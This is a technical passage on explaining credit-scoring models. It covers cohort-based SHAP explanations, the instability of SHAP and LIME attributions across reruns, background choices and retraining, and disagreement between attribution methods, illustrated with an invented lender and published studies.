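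A low average is also weak evidence that a model ignores a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose output clearly varies with a feature even though that feature's SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. This can happen because SHAP with independent filling also runs the model on artificial combinations of features, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel the feature's effect on the real ones. The researchers prove that a small average does justify dropping the feature if the analyst first shuffles every column separately, then computes and averages SHAP values on the shuffled records. Shuffling creates unrealistic applicants, which is acceptable for checking whether the model responds to a feature but not for describing the lender's actual customers.

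### Choosing the cohorts

A lender can choose the cohorts in advance, for instance because a regulator has asked about recent immigrants. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek, 2023) takes this approach with a model that estimates the chance that a shot becomes a goal. It averages SHAP values over all the shots of one team or player, since a single shot is little evidence of performance. The paper also describes two alternatives. An analyst could train a new model on the group's data and explain that, but a lender would then be explaining a model it hadn't used to make its decisions. An analyst could also average the group's predictions, but this would show that the group's scores are low without showing why.

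Comparing predefined groups reveals only differences between the groups the analyst chose. If the lender splits applicants by credit history, the average penalty for high debt is 20 points in both groups, and the model appears to treat debt uniformly. Averaging signed SHAP values can also hide an effect. In the low-income group, the values of −12.5 and +12.5 average to zero if high and low debt are equally common, so an analyst who keeps the signs would conclude that debt has no effect there.

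Herbinger and colleagues instead search for the split with a method called GADGET, which tries each possible division of the data and measures how much the individual curves still differ within the resulting groups. For debt, dividing applicants by history leaves the curves as different as before, while dividing them by income makes the curves within each group identical. GADGET therefore splits on income, and it can then split each group again. The final groups are defined by readable rules, such as "low income".

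The search can pick the wrong feature when features are strongly correlated. In 30 repetitions of a simulation with a neural network, the version based on partial dependence always split on the correct feature when two features had a correlation of 0.7 or less. At a correlation of 0.9, it started with the wrong feature in 30 percent of runs. A version that used only small changes among cases with similar values made no such mistakes, because it avoided evaluating the network on combinations far from its training data. Income and debt may not be that closely correlated in practice, but credit files often contain several features that record nearly the same fact.

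Another approach starts from the local explanations and groups people whose attributions are similar. In *SUBPLEX*, Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018) built a visual tool for this and tried it on a neural network trained on 6,600 credit applicants with 37 features. After setting aside applicants for whom no feature stood out, an expert found five groups. Recent credit inquiries and delinquent accounts dominated the scores of one group, while the age of credit accounts dominated those of another. The expert then added columns of random numbers to the data and retrained the network. These columns received relatively large attributions among applicants who fit none of the main patterns, which suggested the network was less dependable for unusual cases. A global ranking could easily have missed this because there were few such applicants.

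The five data scientists whom Chan and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of the groups themselves. The tool displayed applicants as points on a map, and several interviewees asked what a point's position meant and how the software had produced the groups. A cluster of similar attributions does not come with a description of its members, and it can contain two very different applicants.

*Interpreting Inflammation Prediction Model via Tag-based Cohort Explanation*, by Meng, Larke and colleagues (2024), addresses the missing descriptions. The model uses diet and personal characteristics to predict whether an American adult has high or low inflammation, and is right in 76.4 percent of test cases. The researchers turned characteristics such as sex, smoking and age band into yes-or-no tags. They computed SHAP values for each person, then looked for groups whose members all shared as many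 tags as possible. If several groupings did equally well on tags, they chose the one with the most similar SHAP values within each group. Body mass index dominated the model's predictions, so they used only the SHAP values of 17 food features when grouping people.

The procedure produced four cohorts, each with at least two tags. In both cohorts of people who had ever smoked, the model treated carrots, tomatoes and dried fruit as less protective than it did on average. The researchers connect this with smokers' greater need for vitamin C. Agreement with earlier nutrition research is reassuring, but it is easier to find once the groups are known than to predict beforehand. Alcohol appeared most inflammatory among women who had never smoked, and the researchers could not say whether the model had picked up a hidden cause or was biased.

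The tags describe everyone in a cohort, but people outside it may have the same tags. For example, one cohort consists entirely of women who never smoked, but other women who never smoked are in other cohorts. A bank using this method could say what the members of a cohort have in common, but could not tell from the tags alone whether a new applicant belongs to it.

### Keeping the rest of the population out

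Even with the right cohorts, averaging ordinary SHAP values does not recover the 10- and 30-point effects of high debt. In the low-income group, debt's SHAP value is −12.5 for people with high debt and +12.5 for people with low debt, a difference of 25 instead of 30. In the high-income group the difference is 15 instead of 10. The background data cover the whole population, so a low-income applicant's value depends partly on how debt affects people with high income. Averaging over more applicants does not help, because everyone in the group has the same error. *VARSHAP* (2025) also criticises SHAP for depending on global data when it is supposed to describe local behaviour.

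Using only the cohort as background data removes the error, and the differences become 30 and 10. However, income's SHAP value becomes zero for everyone, since all members of a cohort have the same income. An explanation of the low-income cohort would list debt and credit history but not low income, even though high income would have raised the refused applicant's score by 40 points.

In a simulation by Herbinger and colleagues where a feature's effect depended on several others, GADGET with fixed SHAP values went beyond its first split in about 10 percent of runs on one type of model. When it recomputed the values after each split, it did so in almost 90 percent.

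CohEx makes recomputation part of the search for cohorts. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, want a cohort explanation to have five properties:

- The attributions of the people in a cohort should be close to its average.
- There should be few cohorts.
- The cohorts should occupy separate regions of the data, so that a person can tell where one ends.
- The explanation should not change if the model changes only for people outside the cohort.
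- Both the groups and their explanations should be stable.

The algorithm first picks a few people at random as centres and forms cohorts by assigning everyone else to the nearest centre. It computes each person's attributions using only the members of their cohort as background, and averages them. It then adds or removes centres to find cohorts whose members have more similar attributions, and recomputes the attributions for the new cohorts. It repeats these steps until the cohorts stop improving. Because the result depends on the initial centres, the algorithm runs several times and keeps the best result. Grouping people by their features, while judging the groups by their members' attributions, is called supervised clustering.

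Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on invented patients, bicycle rentals and images of handwritten digits. To test the fourth property, they randomly changed the model's outputs outside a cohort and measured how far the cohort's explanation moved. On the rental data with SHAP, it moved by 0.50 for CohEx and by between 2.5 and 3.6 for three other methods. On the patient data with LIME, only CohEx found a region where family history mattered more than age.

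CohEx also reported more similar attributions within its groups than the other methods did on the rental data. The comparison somewhat favours CohEx, because it is scored on attributions it has recomputed, while the other methods are scored on the originals. As the loan example shows, recomputing can set a feature's attribution to zero throughout a cohort, which removes any variation in that attribution without improving the grouping.

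### Do the same cohorts come back?

CohEx did worst on producing the same groups in a second run. The table compares it with REPID, a forerunner of GADGET. REPID splits the data with a decision tree, and the CohEx paper adapted it to use SHAP or LIME. A score of 100 percent means every run produced identical groups, and 0 is about what chance would produce.

| Data | Attributions | REPID | CohEx |
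|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | SHAP | 100% | 39% |
| Invented patients | LIME | 47% | 41% |
| Bicycle rentals | SHAP | 100% | 44% |
| Bicycle rentals | LIME | 2% | 0% |

On the same data, REPID's tree reproduced its groups perfectly with SHAP but failed to reproduce them with LIME, which points to noise in the local attributions. CohEx adds further instability through its random starting points, and scored poorly even where REPID with SHAP was perfect. Meng and colleagues list this instability as a current limitation, but they also found that adding one random member to a fixed cohort changed CohEx's explanation far less than it changed the other methods' explanations. A lender could therefore run the search once, record the boundaries and keep them, but it would have to justify choosing them over those another run might have produced.

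*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) describes how to keep only groups that recur. The method slightly perturbs the outcomes in the training data, refits the local models 100 times and groups the cases each time. It then counts how often each pair of cases falls into the same group and uses those counts to form the final groups. Applied to 157 cars, it produced three groups with different local models of fuel consumption. A lender could also use the counts to identify applicants whose grouping changes from one refit to the next.

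Small cohorts are a further source of error. If two cohorts have the same spread of attributions, the average for 40 people is five times as uncertain as the average for 1,000. In the inflammation study, a tree-based method predicted attributions best with 16 cohorts, but more than half of those cohorts had fewer than 40 people. Dividing applicants by ten yes-or-no features would create 1,024 cohorts, so a lender with 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten people per cohort. Fewer, larger cohorts give steadier averages but again combine people who differ in important ways.

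### Cohort Shapley: one person explained through similar people

Cohort Shapley explains one person's score, despite its name. It uses only real applicants, whereas ordinary SHAP creates artificial ones by filling in missing features. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) start with the average prediction for everyone, then keep only the people who resemble the target person on one feature, then on two, and so on. The change in the average at each step measures what that feature reveals about the person's score.

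The explanation for the refused applicant starts from 50, the average over all eight equally common kinds of applicant. Keeping only people with low income lowers the average to 35. Keeping only those who also have high debt lowers it to 20, and keeping only those who also have a long history raises it to 30, the applicant's own value. In this order, the attributions are −15 for income, −15 for debt and +10 for history. The method averages over all orders with the Shapley formula, which gives −17.5 for income, −12.5 for debt and +10 for history. SHAP gives the same values here because the features are independent in this population.

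When every feature must match exactly, cohort Shapley is the same as conditional filling from the available records. But it also lets the user decide how close two values must be to count as similar, and a different threshold would give different Shapley values. An applicant who earns 3,000 euros might be compared with everyone who earns between 2,700 and 3,300, so that even an income recorded to the euro has matches. In a data set on Boston housing, Mase and colleagues treated two values as similar if they differed by less than a tenth of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

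The housing data show why avoiding artificial combinations can matter. None of the 506 areas combined a high crime rate with a large share of big building plots, but baseline Shapley created such an area by mixing the target area's features with those of a single reference point. The model's prediction for this artificial area was 14.17, about half its prediction of 28.38 for the target. Baseline Shapley ranked crime as the most important feature, while cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important. The researchers believe that an unreliable prediction for the artificial area caused the difference.

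Cohort Shapley also gave a large value to plot size, which the model hardly used, because areas with large plots tended to differ in other features that the model did use. As with conditional filling in general, this could mislead an applicant who wants to know which entries lowered their score, but it can help an auditor look for redlining, the practice of denying services to people in particular neighbourhoods, often along racial lines. Mase and colleagues caution that a large value for a protected characteristic is a reason to investigate and does not by itself prove redlining.

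Cohort Shapley needs only a table of people and the model's predictions for them, so Mase and colleagues could apply it to COMPAS, whose formula is secret, and estimate how race related to individual defendants' predicted risk. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) sums these individual values for a protected group or for the whole data set. But the signed values cancel out over the whole population, so global versions have to use squares.

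Each restriction leaves fewer people, and the last group may contain only the target person. Mase and colleagues accept that some averages will be poorly determined, but prefer them to predictions for people who could not exist. Their 2022 paper adds confidence intervals, which they compute by repeatedly giving the people in the data random weights. A lender could use these intervals to see when there are too few comparable applicants to support an explanation, but not to decide who ought to count as comparable.

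### Using the explanations after deployment

Developers can use a global ranking to check quickly whether a model relies on something absurd, and cohort explanations to find faults confined to a minority of cases. Global averages can also mislead developers who monitor a model over time. Suppose the share of low-income applicants rises from 50 to 80 percent. The average deduction for high debt rises from 20 to 26 points, although the model has not changed. Now suppose the applicants remain evenly divided between the two income groups, but the lender retrains the model to deduct 20 points from everyone with high debt. The global average stays at 20, although the deduction for high-income applicants has doubled. Separate averages for the two income groups would correctly show no change in the first case and a change in the second.

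To make that comparison, the lender has to keep the cohort definitions fixed. If it searches for new groups every month, a change in the explanation may come from the model, the applicants or the search. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that cohort methods are less prominent in research than other kinds. To show how feature importance changes across subgroups, it recommends a dashboard, which leaves the choice of subgroups to the user.

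Attributions alone cannot show whether a cohort's scores are accurate. The Federal Reserve compared scores with repayments and found that recent immigrants repaid better than their scores implied. A lender can apply Cohort Shapley to the gap between predicted and actual outcomes instead of to the predictions. According to Mase and colleagues, a feature important to this gap is one the model did not use well. The lender could use this to look for groups whose risk it overestimates, provided it knows whether they repaid. It usually lacks that information for people it refused.

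Some statements about a group hold for every member, so they require no averaging. REASONX, a tool by State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), takes a partly completed profile and works out which decisions are possible for it. In the loan model, anyone with low income and high debt is refused whatever their credit history, and anyone with high income is approved. REASONX derives these rules from a decision tree, so for any other kind of model, their accuracy depends on how closely the tree approximates that model.

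The refused applicant needs an explanation of their own score. With the whole population as the baseline, SHAP attributes −17.5 points to low income, −12.5 to high debt and +10 to a long history. These numbers describe the applicant's case better than the global average does, but they do not show that the same debt would have lowered a high-income person's score by only 10 points. An applicant who wants to argue that the lender penalises debt more heavily for poorer people also needs the cohort explanation.

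## The same refusal explained again: what changes when SHAP or LIME is rerun

German Credit is a public data set of about 1,000 loan applicants. For applicant 187, a neural network put the probability of bad credit at 94 percent, which would normally mean a refusal. When Hwang and colleagues explained this prediction with SHAP, the three main reasons were the size of the loan, the applicant's existing credit lines and the length of the loan. They ran SHAP again on the same network and the same applicant, and the three main reasons were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. Five runs gave these results:

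| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range of values | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
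| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Applicant 187 is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

An explanation can change because the program draws a new random sample, somebody chooses different background data, the lender retrains the model, or the applicant's details reach the model in a slightly different form. A lender needs to know which cause is responsible, since a remedy for one may not affect the others.

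### How often the main reasons change

Hwang and colleagues used four data sets: German Credit, Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers), US census data on incomes, and a small set of diabetes patients. For each data set, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and two neural networks, one of them a transformer adapted to tables. They explained every test case five times, with 100 background examples each time. They used one random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices) to train the model and another to draw the background examples, so they could redraw the background while keeping the model, or retrain the model while keeping the explainer's settings.

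Five runs make ten pairs to compare. The top-3 Jaccard distance between two runs is the fraction of features in either top three that appear in only one of them. It is 0 if the runs share all three features, 0.5 if they share two, 0.8 if they share one and 1 if they share none. The order within the top three does not affect it. The researchers also measured the Euclidean distance between the two runs' SHAP values, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.

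To decide which distances counted as large, they simulated random explanations. For the Euclidean distance, they calculated the typical distance between two random divisions of a total of 0.4 among the features. For rankings, they averaged the distance between two slightly shuffled copies of one list. They tried several degrees of randomness and used the lowest result as the threshold.

For the transformer, practically no pair of runs exceeded the Euclidean threshold. The top-3 distance exceeded its threshold in 24 percent of comparisons on the census data, 28 percent on German Credit, 30 percent on the diabetes data and 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit. Because the top-3 threshold is below 0.5, the smallest nonzero distance, each percentage is the share of comparisons in which at least one of the three main reasons changed. The Euclidean threshold is much more lenient. For Give Me Some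 Credit, it is about 0.125 under the researchers' formula, larger than any single SHAP value in the table for applicant 187.

A change in the top three may only mean that the third and fourth features swapped places. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs, and for about two-thirds of borrowers the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. On German Credit and the diabetes data, the top feature differed in only 4 to 6 percent of pairs. The top three differed more often when there were many features, reaching about 80 percent of pairs in a heart-rhythm data set with 278 features.

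### Near-ties and confident predictions

When two features have nearly equal SHAP values, small changes in those values can reorder the reasons for a refusal. Suppose 80 percent of the invented lender's past applicants have high income, a long history and low debt, and score 80. The other 20 percent differ only in having low income, and score 60. Computed against all past applicants, the refused applicant's SHAP values are −24 for income and −22 for debt. A random sample of 100 past applicants might contain 74 with high income and 26 with low income. Computed against that sample, the values are −22.2 for income and −22.6 for debt, so debt becomes the main reason although neither value has changed by as much as 2 points. About 9 percent of random samples of 100 would put debt first.

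Explanations can change between runs even when the model is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (above 90 or below 10 percent) with uncertain ones (between 40 and 60 percent) and found that explanations were generally less consistent for the uncertain ones. On Give Me Some Credit, though, several kinds of model gave confident predictions whose explanations varied even more than those of uncertain ones. The researchers suggest that the individual SHAP values are small in these cases, so the gaps between them are small too. A lender therefore cannot skip the check for applicants like number 187, whose prediction was also confident.

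### Rerunning LIME

Each run of LIME generates a new sample of altered versions of the applicant, and analysts usually set it to keep only the few features that best predict the model's scores for that sample. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran it 100 times on one prediction of a 500-tree model for breast cancer, with 1,000 altered versions per run and five features kept. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs, and their order varied between runs.

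Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, studied the problem on 56,311 loan records from Italian financial institutions. They trained a boosted-tree model with 20 features, ran LIME ten times per applicant, kept seven features in each run and proposed two measures of agreement:

- The Variables Stability Index is the average share of features that two runs have in common. Two runs that share five of their seven features score 71 percent.
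- The Coefficients Stability Index takes one feature at a time, puts a 95 percent confidence interval around its coefficient in each run, and counts how many pairs of intervals overlap. It then averages over the features.

The two indices can differ, because LIME may keep choosing the same features while giving them different coefficients. Very imprecise coefficients can still score well on the second index, because wide intervals overlap easily.

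For one borrower whom the model correctly classed as a good payer, Visani and colleagues found settings under which all ten LIME explanations agreed. The main reasons were a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments in the past year. With a badly chosen neighbourhood width and penalty, LIME produced a different explanation of the same prediction in each run. Instability therefore depends on the settings as well as the method. It also depends on the model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations on German Credit, where a higher score means more stable, and obtained 0.79 for a random forest but 0.64 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model.

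SHAP is usually more stable than LIME in direct comparisons. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four data sets. They measured how far down the ranking a user could trust the order by counting the top features whose values barely overlap across runs. For random forests, SHAP's order was reliable at least as far down as LIME's in 74 percent of cases on one data set and in 96 to 100 percent on the others. On two data sets, the SHAP values were practically identical in every run.

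That seems to contradict the results for applicant 187. The likely explanation is that Conti and colleagues gave both methods the same background data set, so rerunning SHAP redrew only the groups of features, not the people used for comparison. The Give Me Some Credit results also support this explanation. That data set has ten features, and Hwang and colleagues let the program use all 1,024 groups of them, so only the draw of background examples was left to chance.

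### A background that is stable but unrepresentative

A lender can avoid most of the randomness in that draw by condensing its records into 100 typical cases. The usual technique, K-Means, groups the records into 100 clusters and uses the centre of each. Repeated runs produce nearly the same centres, so the explanations hardly change.

Hwang and colleagues compared these stable explanations with explanations that used the full training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features in the K-Means explanation differed from those in the full-data explanation in 89 percent of comparisons. With 100 randomly drawn people as background, the top three differed in 6 percent. Across all model types, the K-Means explanations had a different top three in at least 78 percent of cases, yet their Euclidean distances from the full-data explanations were between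 0.026 and 0.051, well under the threshold of 0.125.

A model's score for an average person generally differs from the average of its scores for real people. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose monthly debt repayments exceed 40 percent of income. It refuses a person who earns 2,000 euros a month and repays 1,000, and accepts a person who earns 6,000 and repays 1,200. It would also accept a person with their average income of 4,000 and average repayments of 1,100. Replacing both people with this average person turns one refusal and one acceptance into two acceptances.

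The K-Means explanation therefore compares the applicant with a different population, and an applicant who received the same explanation five times could not detect this.

### Retraining the model

When a lender retrains its model, the explanations from before and after can differ and both be correct, because they describe different models. The reasons often change even when the decision does not. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small data sets, but redrawing the background changed them more on the two large ones.

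The effect of retraining depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several models with 20 seeds each and compared their global SHAP rankings. On a scale where 1 means the top five features were identical, boosted trees averaged 0.80, random forests 0.76 and a neural network 0.38.

Correlated features are especially likely to swap ranks when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. In boosted trees, whichever feature the program splits on first captures much of the information the two share, so later trees use the other less. Retraining with a different seed can reverse their roles. Over 20 retrainings, income might rank first about half the time and the debt ratio the other half.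 Calculating SHAP values exactly does not prevent this, because each ranking is correct for its own model.

Caraker and colleagues prove that no feature ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retrainings and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the debt ratio, a ranking faithful to both has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same either contradicts one of the models or leaves the two features tied. Of the 77 public data sets they surveyed, 68 percent showed this instability. They conclude that the reasons a US lender gives a refused applicant could depend on the training seed. But the theorem and the survey concern global importance, so the 68 percent does not measure how often an individual's main reason would change.

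### Nearly the same applicant

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued early on that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for a case x, their measure is

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum is over all cases x′ within a small distance of x. It finds the nearby case whose explanation differs most for its distance from x. LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but for a neural network their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points. For a random forest trained on Boston housing data, two almost identical cases received clearly different explanations. Unless the analyst fixes the seed, some of the measured difference may be the variation that appears on rerunning the method for a single case. Dividing by a tiny distance then magnifies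 it.

A large value of L does not prove that the explanation is wrong. In the invented lender's model, high debt subtracts 30 points for a person just below the line for high income and 10 points for a person just above it, so an explanation that stayed the same across the line would be unfaithful. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should stay stable when the model does not depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults wants to see every jump in the model, while a person trying to understand the underlying problem needs the features that matter consistently. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, later proved that for several methods, including SHAP, a smoother model guarantees more similar explanations for similar cases. A lender that wants this stability may therefore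 have to change the model rather than the explainer.

A lender can also change the form of an applicant's details before they reach the model, for instance by recording age in bands. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a band before giving it to a fixed random forest that predicts income. With three bands of equal width, everyone younger than about 41 was recorded as 29. Patel tried six versions, with three, five or ten bands of either equal width or equal numbers of people, and explained the same 120 predictions each time.

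Patel's study also measured how much the attribution for age changed when only the explainer's seed changed. The banding changed SHAP's attribution for age more than a new seed did in all six versions, by a factor of between 2.4 and 59, but changed LIME's more than a new seed did in only two. On a common scale, LIME's attribution for age varied about five times as much as SHAP's between reruns, so a user comparing two single LIME runs could easily have mistaken noise for an effect of the banding. The forest's yes-or-no prediction changed for at most 5.8 percent of people, but between 45 and 94 percent, depending on the version, had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age and no change in the prediction.

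The rankings hardly changed, which Patel reports as a null result. The median overlap between the top three features before and after banding was 100 percent in every version. A lender that tells applicants only their three main reasons would usually have given the same ones, but a lender that also says how much each reason counted would have given different numbers. The median can be 100 percent even when the top three change in a sizeable minority of cases. On Give Me Some Credit, the median overlap would also have been 100 percent, although 49 percent of the transformer's run pairs had different top threes.

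The change in SHAP's values does not show that SHAP failed, either. Patel proves that banding age changes SHAP values exactly as explaining the original model for a person of a different age would, if the ages of the background people were changed too. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they have to change when the predictions do. The study covers one feature, one data set and one model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to credit scoring.

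### Which remedy removes which source of change

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the seed | Nothing, although the output now repeats | The explanation is still one random draw among many |
| More samples or better-chosen ones | Part or all of the sampling variation | Exact ties, background choice, retraining, input changes |
| Exact tree computation | The sampling of feature groups | The background draw, unless the lender uses all its records; background choice, retraining, input changes |
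| Averaging over retrained models | Most of the variation from retraining | Ties; the result no longer describes the deployed model |
| Reporting ranges and rank frequencies | Nothing, but the applicant can see the variation | Every source that the lender did not rerun |

Fixing the seed is the easiest option and the least informative. It would have given applicant 187 the same one of the five explanations every time. A lender that chooses the seed could also pick one that produces the explanation it prefers.

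Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 examples reduced the share of run pairs whose top three features differed from 49 to 19 percent for the transformer on Give Me Some Credit. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training records reduced the share to about zero. On German Credit, between 9 and 13 percent of pairs still differed for the neural networks when Hwang and colleagues used all 790 training records. German Credit's 16 features form 65,536 possible groups, and the program sampled at most 1,024 of them. A lender therefore has to increase both the background and the number of groups sampled, and pay for the extra computing.

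In the loan example, an explanation computed with 1,600 background people would almost never rank debt first. But if 75 percent of past applicants, instead of 80 percent, had scored 80, income and debt would both have an attribution of exactly −22.5, and no sample size would make their order stable.

LIME has the same difficulty with ties. *S-LIME* calculates how many altered cases it needs by testing whether the best candidate feature is reliably ahead of the next one. If n cases give a test statistic of z and the user requires 1.645, the usual value for 95 percent confidence, the method needs about n × (1.645/z)² cases. With 1,000 cases and a z of 0.5, that is roughly 10,800. As the two features approach a tie, z approaches zero and the required number of cases grows without limit, so Zhou and colleagues recommend setting a maximum.

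Better estimators can make repeated explanations more consistent. A method called Compress Then Explain picks background examples that together resemble the full data. On the Give Me Some Credit data set, it reduced the share of pairs of runs with different leading features from 42.9 to 32.0 percent. For LIME, *ITL-LIME* (2025) replaces randomly generated cases with real ones, some of them from a related data set. In one test with a neural network, the overlap between the features chosen in repeated runs was 0.79 for ordinary LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME and 1.00 for ITL-LIME. An earlier variant, D-LIME, was also perfectly repeatable but matched the model less well.

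The width of LIME's neighbourhood involves a similar compromise. If it is narrow, only a few altered cases carry much weight, so the coefficients vary more between runs. Widening it makes them more stable, but the explanation then also describes people less like the applicant. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the width that gives the most stable coefficients while keeping the fit to the model near the applicant above a level the user chooses.

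**Exact computation.** Tree SHAP does not sample feature groups, so it returns the same values every time if the background data is fixed. Hwang and colleagues used sampling methods even for their tree models, to treat all five model types alike. A lender with boosted trees could therefore use Tree SHAP to avoid much of the instability they measured for such models. The lender would still have to justify its choice of background data, and its explanations could still change after retraining.

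Averaging several SHAP runs for one model is mostly another way of taking more samples. If the program uses every group of features, the average of five runs with 100 background people each is the same as one run with all 500. Averaging over retrained models instead evens out differences between the models. Caraker and colleagues train 25 models with different seeds and average their SHAP values, which reduces the rate at which features swap places to below 1 percent. To separate two features, they need about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true gap between the features' importance and σ is how much that gap varies from one model to the next. That is 11 models if σ is twice Δ and 271 if σ is ten times Δ, but truly interchangeable features remain tied however many models are averaged.

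Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, average attributions over three kinds of model: a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Attributions with opposite signs then partly cancel out. Either kind of average may show a developer which features are useful for predicting default. It is a poor answer to a refused applicant, because the lender refused the loan on one particular model's score, and that model may have relied on income even if the other 24 relied on the debt ratio.

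**Reporting the variation.** Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting the range of each feature's values, the range of its ranks and how often it reached the top three. They call the features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs a "stable core". Applicant 187 had none, so the lender would at least have known not to name any three features as the main reasons. They describe the four-of-five rule as an illustration, not a tested standard. With only five runs, a feature with an even chance of reaching the top three in each run would still qualify 19 percent of the time. The ranges also reflect only the variation in what the lender reran. If it had used K-Means, the five explanations would have been nearly identical, giving narrow ranges around values that differed from those for its actual customers.

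## When attribution methods disagree

Taking more samples can make repeated runs of SHAP more consistent, but it will not make SHAP agree with LIME. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

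All but one of the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw values, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP divides up a total. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Many also checked whether one feature they cared about outranked another, such as salary over credit score. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. The last column of the table shows the results for two invented explanations of one refusal. The first gives income −30, debt −20 and credit history +10, and the second gives debt −25, income −20 and credit history −5.

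| Measure | What it calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear on both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear on both lists in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
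| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on the gradient, the slope of the model's output at the case's exact values. Their data covered 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, the 1,000 applicants in German Credit, news sentences and photographs. They ran each sampling method until more samples barely changed the result, so the variation between reruns that Hwang and colleagues measured should explain little of the disagreement.

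For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. Feature agreement was higher, but that measure overstates the methods' consistency here because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists would agree on 71 percent on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features. On the news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1, but LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into ready-made segments, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

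### How practitioners chose

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When Kernel SHAP was one of the two, participants chose it 67 percent of the time. They chose Gradient×Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, only 7 percent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23 percent of cases they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model, and relying on intuition is especially risky for someone looking for faults, because a faulty model may base its predictions on counterintuitive patterns.

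The paper's best-known figure is that 86 percent of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or do not know how to resolve them. This figure comes from 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model. In the journal version, Krishna et al. (2024) write more cautiously that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

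### Different measurements of one refusal

Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose a lender's score adds 2 points for every thousand euros of monthly income and subtracts 10 for every missed payment. An applicant earns 3,000 euros and has missed no payments. The gradient ranks missed payments first, because one missed payment would lower the score by 10 points, while another thousand euros of income would raise it by 2. Gradient×Input ranks income first, because the applicant's income adds 6 points to the score and missed payments subtract none.

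Krishna and colleagues' results for the COMPAS data fit this explanation. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effect of moving from a reference point to the case. But the two slope methods disagreed strongly with the two contribution methods for every model and measure. The pattern was generally the same for the German Credit data. The split was less clear on the news sentences, where the plain gradient and Gradient×Input shared 61 percent of their top 11 features on average.

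The invented lender with three yes-or-no questions gives a similar result. Its refused applicant, with low income, a long credit history and high debt, scores 30:

| What the explanation measures | Low income | Long history | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score if only this answer changed | +40 | −20 | +30 |
| Contribution to the gap from the person who scores 80 | −30 | 0 | −20 |
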